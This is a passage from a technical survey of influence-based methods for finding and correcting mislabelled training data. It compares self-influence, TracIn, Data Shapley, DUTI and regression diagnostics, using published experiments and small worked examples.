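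In a harsher test, Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels on CIFAR-10's automobile and horse images. A logistic regression trained on these labels had a test accuracy of 55%, barely better than guessing. They then ranked the training images by the size of their representer weights. Each training image's contribution to a logit is its representer weight multiplied by its feature similarity to the test image. Over five random splits of the data, this ranking found as many wrong labels as influence functions did, and correcting labels in this order gave higher test accuracy than following the influence-function ranking.

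Yeh and colleagues presented this result as a success for representer points, but it is equally good evidence for ranking examples by their loss. An example's weight for its own label is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to that label. Its loss is $-\log p$. Both rise as $p$ falls, so they rank the examples in the same order. In effect, the experiment compared influence functions with the loss of a penalised logistic regression, and the loss did at least as well.

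### TracIn on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Pruthi and colleagues planted more plausible errors. They first trained a network on correct labels. Then, for 10% of the training images, they replaced the label with the wrong class that this network scored highest, so a cat image was more likely to be labeled "dog" than "ship".

Their CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-56, reached a test accuracy of 93.4% when trained on the original labels and 87.0% when trained on the altered set. In the second case it matched 99.6% of all the training labels, so it had memorised at least 96% of the errors. They compared three rankings, all computed from the network's last layer: influence functions with an exactly inverted Hessian, representer weights, and TracIn, which adds up gradient products over checkpoints saved during training.

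TracIn found more than 80% of the errors in the first 20% of the ranking, while the other two methods each found less than 50%. In a training set of 50,000 images with 5,000 errors, a person who checked the 10,000 top-ranked images would find over 4,000 errors with TracIn and fewer than 2,500 with either of the other methods. Correcting the labels that TracIn found also raised test accuracy more than correcting those the other methods found.

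The mislabelled examples near the top of the ranking varied by checkpoint, with more deer and frogs at the 30th and more trucks at the 150th. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that the network learned different classes at different times. Weighting all the checkpoints equally, instead of by learning rate, made little difference.

On MNIST, the network was small enough to compute both TracIn and influence functions over all 240,000 parameters, using a compressed approximation to the inverse Hessian for influence functions. TracIn again found more of the errors than influence functions or representer weights, regardless of how much of the data was checked. A version of TracIn that followed every training step did only slightly better than the checkpoint version. The networks sometimes failed to converge and the influence estimates were noisy, so this comparison partly reflects how hard it was to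 compute influence functions for such a network.

### How much of this plain loss can do

The main objection to using self-influence is that developers could use the loss instead. They already have it, it requires no Hessians or gradients of single examples, and it should usually be high for mislabeled examples too. Pruthi and colleagues did not include loss as a baseline, so their results do not directly show whether self-influence finds wrong labels better than loss does.

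TracIn's advantage may have less to do with influence than with timing. When an example takes the place of the test example as well, the last-layer TracIn score is

$$\sum_{k} \eta_k \,\lVert g_k \rVert^2 \,\lVert f_k \rVert^2,$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at checkpoint $k$, $f_k$ is the vector of last-layer features, and $\eta_k$ is the learning rate. The formula has no Hessian and no term that compares the example with the rest of the training set. At each checkpoint it depends on how badly the model fits the example and how long its feature vector is. Other examples matter because they affect how soon the model fits this one. A network tends to learn well-supported labels early and to memorise unsupported ones late, so a wrong label keeps a large gradient for longer.

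The table gives invented probabilities for the recorded labels of two training images at three checkpoints in a two-class problem. One image has a wrong label and the other has a correct one. The squared misfit is the square of one minus the probability of the recorded label.

| | Wrong label | Correct label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the three checkpoints | 0.05, 0.20, 0.98 | 0.70, 0.95, 0.99 | |
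| Loss at the last checkpoint | 0.020 | 0.010 | 2 |
| Sum of squared misfits | 1.54 | 0.093 | 17 |
| Sum of losses | 4.63 | 0.42 | 11 |

At the end of training, the network has memorised the wrong label, so the loss barely separates the two images. The sum of squared misfits over the checkpoints, which TracIn uses, separates them clearly, but so does the sum of the losses over the same checkpoints. The summed loss would therefore be a fair baseline for TracIn, and it needs no gradients.

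In *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025), Tan, Wu and colleagues did compare influence scores with loss. They altered 20% of the labels in three image datasets and trained a network on each. They also changed 20% of the answers in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 8B on it. The table gives the percentage of the errors that fell in the top 20% of each ranking, where a perfect ranking would put all of them.

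| Ranking | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Loss | 28.7 | 21.2 | 19.5 | 28.4 |
| Influence functions | 42.2 | 21.1 | 19.1 | 67.2 |
| EK-FAC | 42.8 | 25.4 | 17.2 | 67.1 |
| TracIn | 79.5 | 76.3 | 46.4 | 78.4 |
| Diff-In | 91.4 | 88.2 | 53.6 | 86.1 |

Tan and colleagues' method, Diff-In, adds up estimated changes in an example's influence from one training step to the next. It performed best in their own comparison, so its lead needs independent confirmation. The differences among the older methods are more informative, though these figures also come from a single group.

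On Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, influence functions tied with loss, and neither did noticeably better than random checking. On CIFAR-100, influence functions had found more of the errors after 20% of the data was checked, but loss was ahead after 30%, with 49.5% of the errors against 45.0%. Influence functions won clearly and stayed ahead only on the maths problems. Using EK-FAC, the layer-by-layer approximation to the curvature, hardly changed the results, which suggests that the choice of solver was not the main problem.

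TracIn beat loss by a wide margin on all four datasets. But loss performed close to random, as would be expected if the network had memorised its training labels. If Tan and colleagues had summed the loss over the course of training, its results might have been much closer to TracIn's. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that self-influence has a firmer theoretical basis than simple heuristics such as the size of the loss, but they did not test whether it finds more errors.

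The gap between influence functions and TracIn is also smaller on easy data. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) mislabelled a random 20% of MNIST and trained a network with one hidden layer. Their method measures how easily the gradients of batches that contain an example can be told apart from the gradients of batches that do not. It beat TracIn by an average of only 0.05%, influence functions by 3.83%, and TRAK, which works with compressed gradients from several models, by 13.85%.

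Panda and colleagues also showed that these rankings depend on the order of the training data and the random seed. They trained a network twice on part of MNIST, swapping only the first two images of the digit 1 between runs. The same image had a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. Across random seeds, influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all selected noticeably different sets of examples. Someone who can check only a few hundred labels may therefore see a different few hundred after retraining.

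### Random flips and real mistakes

Randomly flipped labels are easy to plant, but they make the search easier. A horse image with a flipped label usually appears among many correctly labelled horses, so no other example supports its wrong label. Real annotators make mistakes for reasons, and the same reason can lead to many similar mistakes. If an annotator believes that all ponies are donkeys, the mislabelled ponies support one another's wrong labels.

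Cook's distance missed the faulty point (5, 1) once it was duplicated, and self-influence misses it too. The loss times leverage of each copy falls to 1.90, below the correct points (4, 8) at 4.05 and (1, 2) at 2.91.

Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, tested this on six real datasets, three of images and three of tabular data. They ranked the training examples in four ways, all based on TracIn scores from the last layer. One ranking used self-influence. The other three combined each training example's influence on held-out examples as a plain sum, as an average of absolute values, or class by class.

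With 10% of the labels flipped at random, self-influence worked best. The plain sum did worst because positive and negative scores cancelled. But self-influence found errors less reliably when fewer labels were wrong, and its performance dropped substantially when all the errors were in one class, especially for networks trained from scratch. The one-class test also contained fewer errors overall, so the drop could be due to errors supporting one another, to errors being rare, or to both.

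When few labels are wrong, even a good ranking can flag mostly correct ones. Suppose that 90% of wrong labels and 2% of correct ones score above a threshold. In a dataset of 10,000 examples with 1,000 errors, 1,080 examples pass the threshold, and 83% of them are errors. If the dataset has only 100 errors, 288 examples pass, and only 31% of them are errors. Myrtakis and colleagues cite estimates that between 8% and 20% of labels in real datasets are wrong, but a carefully checked dataset may have far fewer. They also used the known number of errors to decide how many examples to flag. In practice, nobody knows this number, so the person checking labels has to stop when new errors become too rare to justify the effort.

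In a more extreme case of shared errors from the same study, Myrtakis and colleagues added pictures of one type of clothing to the handwritten digits and labelled them all as the same digit. None of the four rankings separated these pictures from the digits, although any person would spot a shirt labelled "3". The network predicted the assigned label for every one of them. It had so many examples of this type of clothing labelled "3" that it could predict the label of any one picture without training on that picture. The rankings also failed to pick out images that the researchers had corrupted with stripes or changes in brightness.

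False alarms come mainly from unusual but correctly labeled examples. Feldman and Zhang found a self-influence above 0.25 for 18,099 CIFAR-100 images, more than a third of the training set, and it is hard to believe that so many labels are wrong. Many of these images are probably rare views of their class. Deleting every high-scoring image without checking it would remove them along with the mislabeled ones.

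Jung and colleagues' experiments suggest when such false alarms appear. They studied datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually goes with the label, such as the sea behind nearly every seagull, and tried to find the correctly labelled exceptions, such as a seagull in a desert. Self-influence from a fully trained network was poor at this. When they flagged as many examples as there were exceptions, in most cases fewer than a quarter of the flagged examples were exceptions. They explain that a seagull in a desert still looks like a seagull, so the other seagulls support its label once the network has learned what seagulls look like.

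Jung and colleagues got better results when they computed self-influence after only five passes through the data, using a loss that encouraged the network to rely on the easy pattern. The network then still depended on the background, which suggested the wrong class for the exceptions. Using early checkpoints may therefore put more correctly labelled exceptions at the top of a list of suspected errors, but these checkpoints also contain evidence of wrong labels that is lost once the network memorises them. The researchers did not measure this trade-off because they added no wrong labels to these datasets.

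There is much less evidence on natural errors than on planted ones. Zhu and Cangelosi ranked the images in the unaltered MNIST by self-influence and judged 16 of the top 20 to be wrongly labelled or ambiguous. Two images labelled "3" looked more like misshapen 8s, two labelled "7" resembled a 4 or a 9, and one labelled "2" was barely legible. The result is striking because most MNIST digits are easy to read, and it fits with what the Cylance team found when they inspected influential programs. But Zhu and Cangelosi knew that the images came from the top of the ranking when they judged them, and they did not inspect the 20 highest-loss images for comparison.

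Their count also combines errors with ambiguous cases, which the standard test leaves out. That test uses simulated errors, so the original label is known and can always be restored. A person who finds a digit that could be a 3 or an 8 may have no correct label to assign, and has to decide whether to keep the image, delete it, or give it less weight.

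## Removing and relabelling examples by their effect on held-out data

Self-influence picks out labels that a model can fit only by making a special adjustment, but it does not show whether the model would be better without them. Someone who mainly wants fewer errors can instead set aside examples with trusted labels and estimate how each training example affects the loss on them. They then remove, relabel or give less weight to the training examples that raise this loss, retrain the model, and measure its error on a third set that they used for neither training nor scoring.

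With influence functions, the held-out influence of a training example $z$ is the sum of its scores over the held-out set $V$:

$$\sum_{v \in V} \text{score}(z, v) = \frac{1}{n}\Big[\sum_{v \in V} \nabla L(v, \hat{\theta})\Big]^T H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat{\theta}).$$

A negative sum means that removing $z$ should lower the held-out loss. One solve is enough for the whole held-out set, because a program can add up the gradients first.

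### A correct label can be harmful

Suppose again that the five points (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6), (4, 8) and (5, 1) correctly record plant growth at five doses of fertiliser, the last of which is poisonous. The held-out set has four plants, which received doses 1 to 4 and grew by 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their total squared loss is 19.4 under the line fitted to all five points and zero under the line fitted without the fifth. The fifth point is therefore harmful, even though it is recorded correctly.

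If the held-out set also includes a plant that received dose 5 and grew by 1, the total loss is 32.4 with the fifth point and 81 without it, so that point is now helpful. A point's held-out influence depends on which cases the held-out set contains, and on the model, since a curve could have fitted all five points.

A wrong label can also be harmless to the model trained on it. One mislabelled cat image among thousands of correctly labelled ones may not noticeably change any held-out prediction. Correcting that label would not reduce the model's error much, but it could still matter to someone who uses the dataset to test other models.

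### Retracing a training run

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, wanted a held-out score that would work for neural networks that had not reached a minimum. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual way of training in small batches. They asked how the final parameters would differ if the same training run, with the same starting parameters and batches, had skipped one example. Their method estimates the answer for every example by going through the run backwards:

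1. During training, save the parameters $\theta_t$, the batch and the learning rate $\eta_t$ at every step.
2. After training, let $u$ be the gradient of the average held-out loss at the final parameters.
3. Starting from the last step, add $\frac{\eta_t}{b}\, u \cdot \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$ to the score of each example $z$ in the batch, where $b$ is the batch size.
4. Replace $u$ with $u - \eta_t H_t u$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on that batch, and go back to the step before.

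The fourth step accounts for how later training amplifies or reduces an example's effect, which TracIn ignores. In the one-parameter model with targets 2, 3 and 10, training ended at 4.85 after three passes. It would have ended at 1.89 if the run had skipped the 10. Retracing the run gives an estimate of 2.34, which is off because the Hessians still include the 10. TracIn gave the 10 a total score of almost zero for a test target of 3, although skipping it would have lowered the test loss from 3.4 to 1.2.

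Hara and colleagues first checked the scores on samples of 200 training examples by retraining without each one. They measured agreement between the estimated and actual effects with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. For logistic regression on three datasets, tau was between 0.93 and 0.95, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 for influence functions. For a small neural network, it was 0.75 on census data, 0.45 on newsgroup posts and 0.45 on handwritten digits, compared with 0.54, 0.37 and 0.27 for influence functions. The method is more accurate than influence functions, but far from exact for networks. Its error bound for non-convex losses also grows exponentially with the square root of the number of training steps, so it guarantees little about long runs.

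They then tried to improve image networks trained on 50,000 MNIST digits and 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, without deliberately adding any errors to the data. They used 10,000 held-out images to score each training set. Removing the 100 images that retracing ranked most harmful reduced the test error in 25 of 30 random splits of the data on MNIST and 26 of 30 on CIFAR-10. The average improvement was statistically significant for removals of 10 to 1,000 images on MNIST and 10 to 100 on CIFAR-10. Influence functions also produced some significant improvements, but smaller ones. Removing random images or those that two outlier detectors found most unusual produced no significant improvement. One of the detectors tended to choose images with noisy or vivid backgrounds, while retracing chose images with confusing shapes or backgrounds.

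The improvements were consistent, but Hara and colleagues showed their size only in plots. In the main experiment, they removed the images only for the last of 20 passes through the data, so the images still contributed to most of the training. The scores are also specific to one training run.

Saving the parameters at every step takes a lot of storage. With 50,000 images in batches of 64, 20 passes take about 15,600 steps, and a network with ten million parameters would need over 600 gigabytes. Retracing only the last pass reduces this to about 31 gigabytes, and in these experiments it worked about as well as retracing all 20.

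### Removing patients by Shapley value

Ghorbani and Zou ranked examples by Data Shapley, the average improvement in held-out performance from adding an example to a random subset of the training set. They used records from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict who would be diagnosed with breast or skin cancer. Each training set had 1,000 patients, half of whom were later diagnosed. Logistic regression on 285 features was 68.7% accurate for breast cancer and 56.4% for skin cancer, compared with 50% for guessing.

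They removed patients from the training data one at a time and retrained the model each time. Accuracy fell when they started with the most valuable patients and rose when they started with the least valuable. They computed the values on one set of 1,000 patients and measured accuracy on another, so the gains do not come from fitting the removals to the patients used to compute the values.

Ghorbani and Zou also used the values to choose new data. They trained a second model to predict a patient's value from the patient's features and diagnosis, and used it to rank 2,000 candidates. Adding the candidates with the highest predicted values improved accuracy faster than adding random ones, and adding those with the lowest could reduce accuracy.

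One experiment tested ways to find wrong labels planted in datasets of emails, flowers and clothing. Checking examples in order from least to most valuable found the errors with the fewest inspections. Ranking examples by their leave-one-out effects worked reasonably well for the logistic regression on flowers, but was little better than random checking for the other two models.

Ghorbani and Zou also used the values to adapt a model to data unlike its training set. They calculated each training example's value using a sample of the new data, deleted the examples with negative values, and weighted the rest in proportion to their values.

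| Task | Training data | New data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising seven kinds of skin lesion | 1,155 images from a web search | Images taken and labelled by experts | 29.6% | 37.8% |
| Classifying faces by gender | Photographs of which 21% show women | Photographs balanced by sex and skin colour | 84.1% | 91.5% |
| Tagging veterinary notes with diseases | Notes from a university clinic | Notes from a private practice | 87.5% | 90.1% |

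These gains were measured on new data not used for scoring. Deletion and reweighting were applied together, so the results do not show how much each contributed. A useful comparison for the skin lesions would be a model trained directly on the 400 expert-labelled images used for scoring, since those labels are already available.

An example's value can change a great deal when the model changes. Ghorbani and Zou valued the data from 22 British health centres for ten cancer prediction tasks, using three kinds of model. The rank correlation between the centres' values averaged about 0.5 for logistic regression and random forests, and 0.32 for logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier. For one cancer, the correlation between logistic regression and the nearest-neighbour classifier was −0.17. A dataset cleaned for one model may therefore be a poor choice for another, and anyone who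 publishes a cleaned dataset should say which model and held-out data produced the scores. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) argues for this kind of openness.

### Changing the label instead

Deleting a photograph of a dog labelled "cat" removes a wrong label but also discards a useful picture of a dog. *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling* (Kong, Shen and Huang, 2022) therefore proposed relabelling harmful examples instead of discarding them or giving them less weight.

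Logistic regression shows why relabelling can help more than deletion. The gradients for an example's two possible labels point in opposite directions, so if the recorded label is harmful, the other label is helpful, to a first approximation. Let $p$ be the probability the model assigns to the other label. If deleting the example lowers the held-out loss by an estimated amount $a$, flipping its label lowers the loss by an estimated $a/p$. With $p = 0.9$, flipping is about 1.1 times as effective as deletion, and with $p = 0.1$ it is ten times as effective.

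The second case calls for caution because the model already gives the recorded label a probability of 90%. The estimated gain from flipping a label depends on the example's input but not on how well the model fits the label, so a large gain is not evidence that the label is wrong. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) reports that, for two-class models with a convex loss, relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples can flip a given prediction. A program that relabels examples automatically could therefore improve the model's predictions on held-out data by replacing correct labels with wrong ones.

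Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, limit this risk by looking for the smallest change to the labels that would make the model agree with a few examples checked by an expert. A person then reviews the proposed changes. Their method, DUTI, lets each training example $i$ divide its label among the classes, with a share $\delta_{ij}$ for class $j$. It chooses the shares that minimise

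$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} c_k L(\tilde{z}_k, \theta) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\gamma\,(1 - \delta_{i,y_i}) + \sum_j \delta_{ij} L((x_i, j), \theta)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ is the model trained on the changed labels. The first term is the loss on the $m$ trusted examples $\tilde{z}_k$, weighted by the expert's confidence $c_k$. Inside the brackets, the part with $\gamma$ penalises moving away from the recorded labels, and the sum over classes keeps the model consistent with the new ones.

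The program starts with $\gamma$ large enough that hardly any labels change. It then repeatedly halves $\gamma$, solves the problem again, and flags each example whose largest share has moved to a new class. It stops when it has flagged more examples than the expert is willing to check. Examples flagged earlier rank higher, and the new class is the suggested correction. Influence functions are a first-order approximation to a simpler version of this method. They estimate how the trusted loss changes as each label begins to move, while DUTI retrains the model as the labels change.

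Trusted examples are most useful when wrong labels support one another, since self-influence often misses such errors. Zhang, Zhu and Wright tested DUTI on German loan records that earlier researchers had suspected of bias against applicants aged 25 or under. They trained a model on 620 older applicants and treated its decisions as correct for everyone. By this standard, 96 of the 340 labels in their training set were wrong. They did the same with census records of income, using a model trained on men, and counted 218 wrong labels out of 1,000. With 40 trusted examples in each case, DUTI found the errors more accurately than influence functions or a search for the training examples nearest to the trusted ones.

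These errors are simulated, and each test assumes that the model trained on one group would be right about the other. For a third test, they had a network label 400 digits from blurred copies, and 133 of the labels were wrong. Given 160 trusted digits, DUTI suggested the right correction for more than half of these errors within 200 attempts. It was clearly better than influence functions at suggesting corrections, but only slightly better at finding the errors. All three training sets were small and had error rates above 20%, and the method could handle only a few thousand examples because it retrains the model so often. Research on labelling bias continues, for instance in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026).

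Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*, considered data that arrive one example at a time. Earlier systems asked a person to check a new label if the model disagreed with it, but never went back to labels they had already accepted. The new method, CINCER, works as follows:

1. When a new example arrives, subtract the probability the model assigns to its label from the probability of the model's own prediction. Accept the example if the difference is below a threshold, which was 0.2 in the experiments.
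2. Otherwise, look among the training examples that carry the predicted label, and choose the one that most lowers the probability of the new example's label.
3. Show both examples to the annotator, who can relabel either or both.
4. Retrain the model and continue.

Suppose a new image of a digit is labelled "4", but the model predicts "9". The annotator sees it beside the training image labelled "9" that did the most to push the model away from "4". If that training image is clearly a 9, the new label is probably wrong. If it is really a 4, the model learned from a wrong label, and the annotator can correct that label.

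The score in step 2 is an ordinary influence score with the new example in place of the test example. Teso and colleagues found the usual Hessian calculation unstable on noisy data, so they replaced the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which has no negative curvature, and used only the network's last layer.

They tested the method on five datasets with 20% of the labels changed at random. It cleaned 33% to 80% more examples than two alternatives, one that showed no second example and one that deleted the second example if the new label was correct. It detected about 75% of the wrong labels, compared with about 50% for the other methods, and only about 5% of its queries contained no wrong label. Relabelling the second example also gave better predictions than deleting it. The experiments were small, with 21 to 58 queries on each of four datasets, and did not test whether seeing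 the pairs helps human annotators decide.

### When the held-out set is too small or too narrow

Choosing examples to remove is a form of training on the held-out set, so it can overfit to that set. Suppose the held-out set for the model that predicts the mean of 2, 3 and 10 contains a single target, 9. The 2 and the 3 are both harmful, and deleting them lowers the held-out loss from 16 to 1, but the model then predicts 10 for everything. With thousands of training examples and a small held-out set, many harmless examples will have negative scores by chance. A separate test set, like the one in the cancer experiments, can reveal this overfitting but not prevent it.

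A large held-out set can still give too little weight to rare cases. Suppose it contains 950 people from a majority group and 50 from a minority, and a training example raises the loss by 0.001 for each majority member and lowers it by 0.01 for each minority member. The total effect is $0.95 - 0.5 = 0.45$, so the example counts as harmful, although it helps each minority member ten times as much as it hurts each majority member. With 500 people from each group, the total would be $0.5 - 5 = -4.5$, and the same example would count as helpful.

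Ghorbani and Zou's results suggest that this happens in practice. They divided hospital patients into 146 groups by age, race and gender and found that groups from racial minorities tended to have lower values. In the gender classification task, where the data used for scoring were balanced by sex and skin colour, every image with a negative value showed a man, and the most valuable fifth of the images showed women. A balanced held-out set is therefore a sensible precaution, but building one requires knowing which groups matter.

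A low value can also reflect a real difference between populations. Data from the Nottingham health centre had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but Nottingham patients with and without a diagnosis did not differ significantly in age. Ghorbani and Zou suggested that the centre's unusual population explained the low value. If so, the records may be correct, and deleting them could make the model worse for patients in Nottingham.

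A model can contradict trusted examples even when every training label follows the true pattern. Zhang, Zhu and Wright describe three ways this can happen: the model is too simple for the pattern, it has few training examples near the trusted ones, or it has overfitted noisy data. DUTI would still flag training examples in all three cases. Zhang and colleagues advise an expert who finds nothing wrong with the flagged labels to suspect the model or the coverage of the data.

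### Scores for each class

Summing an example's influence over a held-out set can also hide a wrong label. A photograph of a dog labelled "cat" harms predictions for dogs but can help predictions for cats by pushing the model towards "cat", so the two effects partly cancel. Myrtakis and colleagues (2025) found that the plain sum was the worst of their four rankings for this reason.

In *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023) therefore compute an average score for each class in the held-out set and keep the lowest average. The table gives an invented case with three classes, using dot products of last-layer gradients. The model gives each image's true class a probability of 0.9, and two images have a feature similarity of 1 if they share a true class and 0.2 otherwise.

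| Training image | Score on dogs | Score on cats | Score on birds | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog labelled "cat" | −0.135 | +0.029 | −0.002 | −0.036 | −0.135 |
| Dog labelled "dog" | +0.015 | −0.002 | −0.002 | +0.004 | −0.002 |

The lowest score separates the two images by about 0.13, and the average by only 0.04.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues explain the pattern differently, arguing that scores between classes are mostly noise. They argue that as a model grows confident, gradients from different classes become nearly perpendicular, while products of gradients within a class stay larger by a factor of about the number of classes. But their formulas give a factor of one less than the number of classes, so with two classes the products are the same size. They observed the same pattern on film reviews, which have two classes, so this argument cannot be the whole explanation.

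They tested the method on BERT and a similar model for program code, after randomly changing labels in four datasets. Scores for each class found errors more accurately than plain averages and varied less between runs, without extra computation, except with cosine similarity, which discards the size of the gradients and therefore some of the evidence that a label is wrong. They used 50 trusted examples per class, and using anywhere from 10 to 1,000 made no significant difference. This suggests that a small held-out set is enough to find random label errors, but the experiments did not test whether it is enough to choose removals that lower a model's error. The lowest class score also ignores any benefit an example has for other classes, so it is better suited to choosing labels for a person to check than to deciding what to delete.

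### When several examples go at once

An example's score can also change as other examples are removed from the training set. Suppose a model predicts the mean of its training targets, which are 1, 1, 6 and 6, and the held-out target is 2.5. The model predicts 3.5, so the squared loss is 1. Removing either 6 lowers the prediction to 2.67 and the loss to 0.03, so each 6 is harmful. But removing both lowers the prediction to 1 and raises the loss to 2.25, because the second 6 becomes helpful once the first is gone.

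Duplicated errors can cause the opposite problem by hiding one another, as the copied bad point did in the regression. Rubinstein and Hopkins's correction for leverage cannot detect either problem because it adds up the effects of deleting points one at a time.

A safer procedure is to remove a few examples, retrain, and compute new scores before removing more. This requires more training runs but shows when further removals stop helping. Hara and colleagues found no significant improvement on CIFAR-10 when they removed more than 100 images at once. Interactions between the images could explain this, but the images further down the ranking may also have been less harmful to begin with.

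## Checking and cleaning datasets with numerical targets

A numerical target can be wrong by any amount, whereas a class label is either right or wrong. Recording a $500,000 house price as $501,000 does almost no harm, but leaving off a zero may distort the whole model. There is also no short list of possible corrections to try. In a dataset of cats and dogs, an example mislabeled "cat" must be a dog, but a price that looks too low could have almost any true value.

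Squared loss makes large errors especially damaging. Suppose five points at $x = 1, \dots, 5$ lie exactly on the line $y = 2x$, and somebody records the last target as 100 instead of 10. The leverage of that point is 0.6, so the prediction at $x = 5$ rises by $0.6 \times 90 = 54$, from 10 to 64, and the prediction at $x = 1$ falls from 2 to −16. With a second extra zero, both changes would be eleven times as large. Unlike logistic regression, least squares puts no limit on the damage one wrong target can do.

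In least squares, automatically replacing a suspicious target with the prediction of a model fitted without that case gives exactly the same coefficients as deleting the case. The new point lies on the line that already fits the other cases best, so adding it doesn't move the line. A correction that adds information has to come from a source outside the model, such as the original paper record or a second measurement.

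### Cut-offs and what to do with flagged points

Statisticians turned the regression diagnostics into rules of thumb for choosing which cases to examine. The table applies some common rules to the five points, including the faulty reading (5, 1), with $n = 5$ and $p = 2$.

| Measure | Usual cut-off | Cut-off here | Value for (5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studentised residual, ignoring sign | 2 | 2 | 1.73 |
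| Leverage | $2p/n$ | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Cook's distance | 1, or $4/n$ | 1, or 0.8 | 2.25 |
| DFFITS, ignoring sign | $2\sqrt{p/n}$ | 1.26 | infinite |

The faulty point passes the checks on misfit and leverage, and only the two measures that combine them flag it.

Cut-offs work less well in large datasets. For a case of average leverage, Cook's distance is roughly $t^2/n$, where $t$ is the studentised residual. A cut-off of $4/n$ therefore flags every such case with $t$ above 2 or below −2. If the noise is normally distributed, that is about one case in twenty, even when every target is correct. In a dataset of 50,000 cases, an analyst would have to check more than 2,000. With a cut-off of 1, a case of average leverage would need a studentised residual above 220 to be flagged, so the rule would miss nearly every error.

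Textbooks advise finding out why a case stands out before deleting it. If the target was mistyped, the analyst can correct it. If the case does not belong in the study, such as a factory in a dataset of houses, the analyst can justify excluding it regardless of how well the model fits it. If the case is correct, the model may need a curve or another input.

Deleting badly fitting cases without such a reason also makes a model look better than it is. If the noise is normal and the data contain no errors, deleting the worst-fitting 5% of cases shrinks the standard deviation of the residuals by about 13%, so the analyst will report too little uncertainty. Some of the remaining cases may then exceed the cut-offs, which could lead the analyst to delete more.

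### Self-influence among Californian houses

Pruthi and colleagues looked at self-influence as well as the proponents for Palo Alto in their work on Californian house prices, which used a network with three hidden layers and 168,000 parameters. Examples with high self-influence came from densely populated places, and those with low self-influence came from sparsely populated ones. The researchers read high self-influence as a sign of memorisation, which they considered reasonable where the model has many examples and harmful where it has few.

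Leverage would produce the opposite pattern, since a house with few neighbours should have more pull on its own prediction. Memorisation also seems an unlikely explanation, because the network explained almost as much of the variance in the test prices (70%) as in the training prices (72%). Under squared loss, self-influence grows with the square of the residual, so it may simply have been high where prices were hardest to predict. Pruthi and colleagues did not look for wrong prices or correct any, so the example does not show whether TracIn can clean such a dataset.

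### The smallest change that corrects a prediction

Cadamuro, Gilad-Bachrach and Zhu (2016), in *Debugging Machine Learning Models*, started from a wrong prediction and asked which small change to the training targets would correct it. They call the wrong prediction a bug and the change a fix. For least squares, they could solve the problem exactly. If the fix adds $\Delta_i$ to each training target, the prediction for a test input $x_*$ changes by

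$$\sum_i a_i \Delta_i, \qquad a = x_*^T (X^T X)^{-1} X^T.$$

The weights $a_i$ depend only on the inputs, so the formula holds for changes of any size. The best fix minimises

$$\Big(r - \sum_i a_i \Delta_i\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\Delta_i|,$$

where $r$ is the correct test target minus the current prediction. The penalty adds up the sizes of the changes, which favours changing a few targets over changing many. When there is one wrong prediction, the best fix usually changes a single target, the one with the largest weight. The same method works for Gaussian processes, which also predict a weighted sum of the training targets.

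The five points show both the appeal of this method and its main weakness. The line fitted to them predicts 4.4 at $x = 4$, where the correct answer is 8. The fifth point has the largest weight, 0.4, so with a very small penalty the fix adds $3.6/0.4 = 9$ to its target, changing the faulty 1 to the correct value of 10.

At $x = 1$, however, the line predicts 3.8 instead of 2. The first point has the largest weight there, 0.6, so the fix lowers its target from 2 to −1, although that target was correct. The weights do not depend on the training targets, so when given a single wrong prediction, the method picks the target that can correct it with the smallest change, whether or not that target is wrong. Correcting both predictions at once solves the problem here, because the smallest change that does so adds 9 to the fifth target and leaves the others alone. Someone using the method should therefore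 give it several wrong predictions together, as Zhang and colleagues later did with the trusted examples in DUTI.

Cadamuro and colleagues did not test the least-squares method on data. Their only experiment had a yes-or-no target: whether a flight would be more than 15 minutes late. It used 500,000 flights and an ensemble of decision trees. They had no exact solution for this model, so to correct a misclassified flight, they changed the labels of the training flights most similar to it. Measuring similarity by the paths that flights took through the trees was often several times as effective at correcting the error as using ordinary distance between the inputs. Retraining on the changed labels did not noticeably affect accuracy on other flights.

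### Influence in boosted decision trees

Many models for tables of data are gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts examples by a series of questions, such as "Is the house more than 30 years old?", until each example reaches a leaf. Every leaf holds a number, and the prediction for an example is the sum of the numbers from the leaves it reaches in all the trees. In regression, each new tree is fitted to the residuals that the earlier trees left. The ordinary influence formula does not apply to these models because the questions cannot change by an infinitesimal amount.

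*Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues, 2018) avoids the difficulty by keeping the questions in each tree fixed and calculating how the leaf values would change. LeafRefit recalculates these values without one example, while LeafInfluence uses derivatives instead. If a leaf contains residuals of 2, 3 and 10, its value is their mean, 5, apart from the learning rate. Removing the 10 lowers the value to 2.5, as in the one-parameter model. This changes the residuals that the next tree has to fit, so the calculation must follow the effects through all the later trees.

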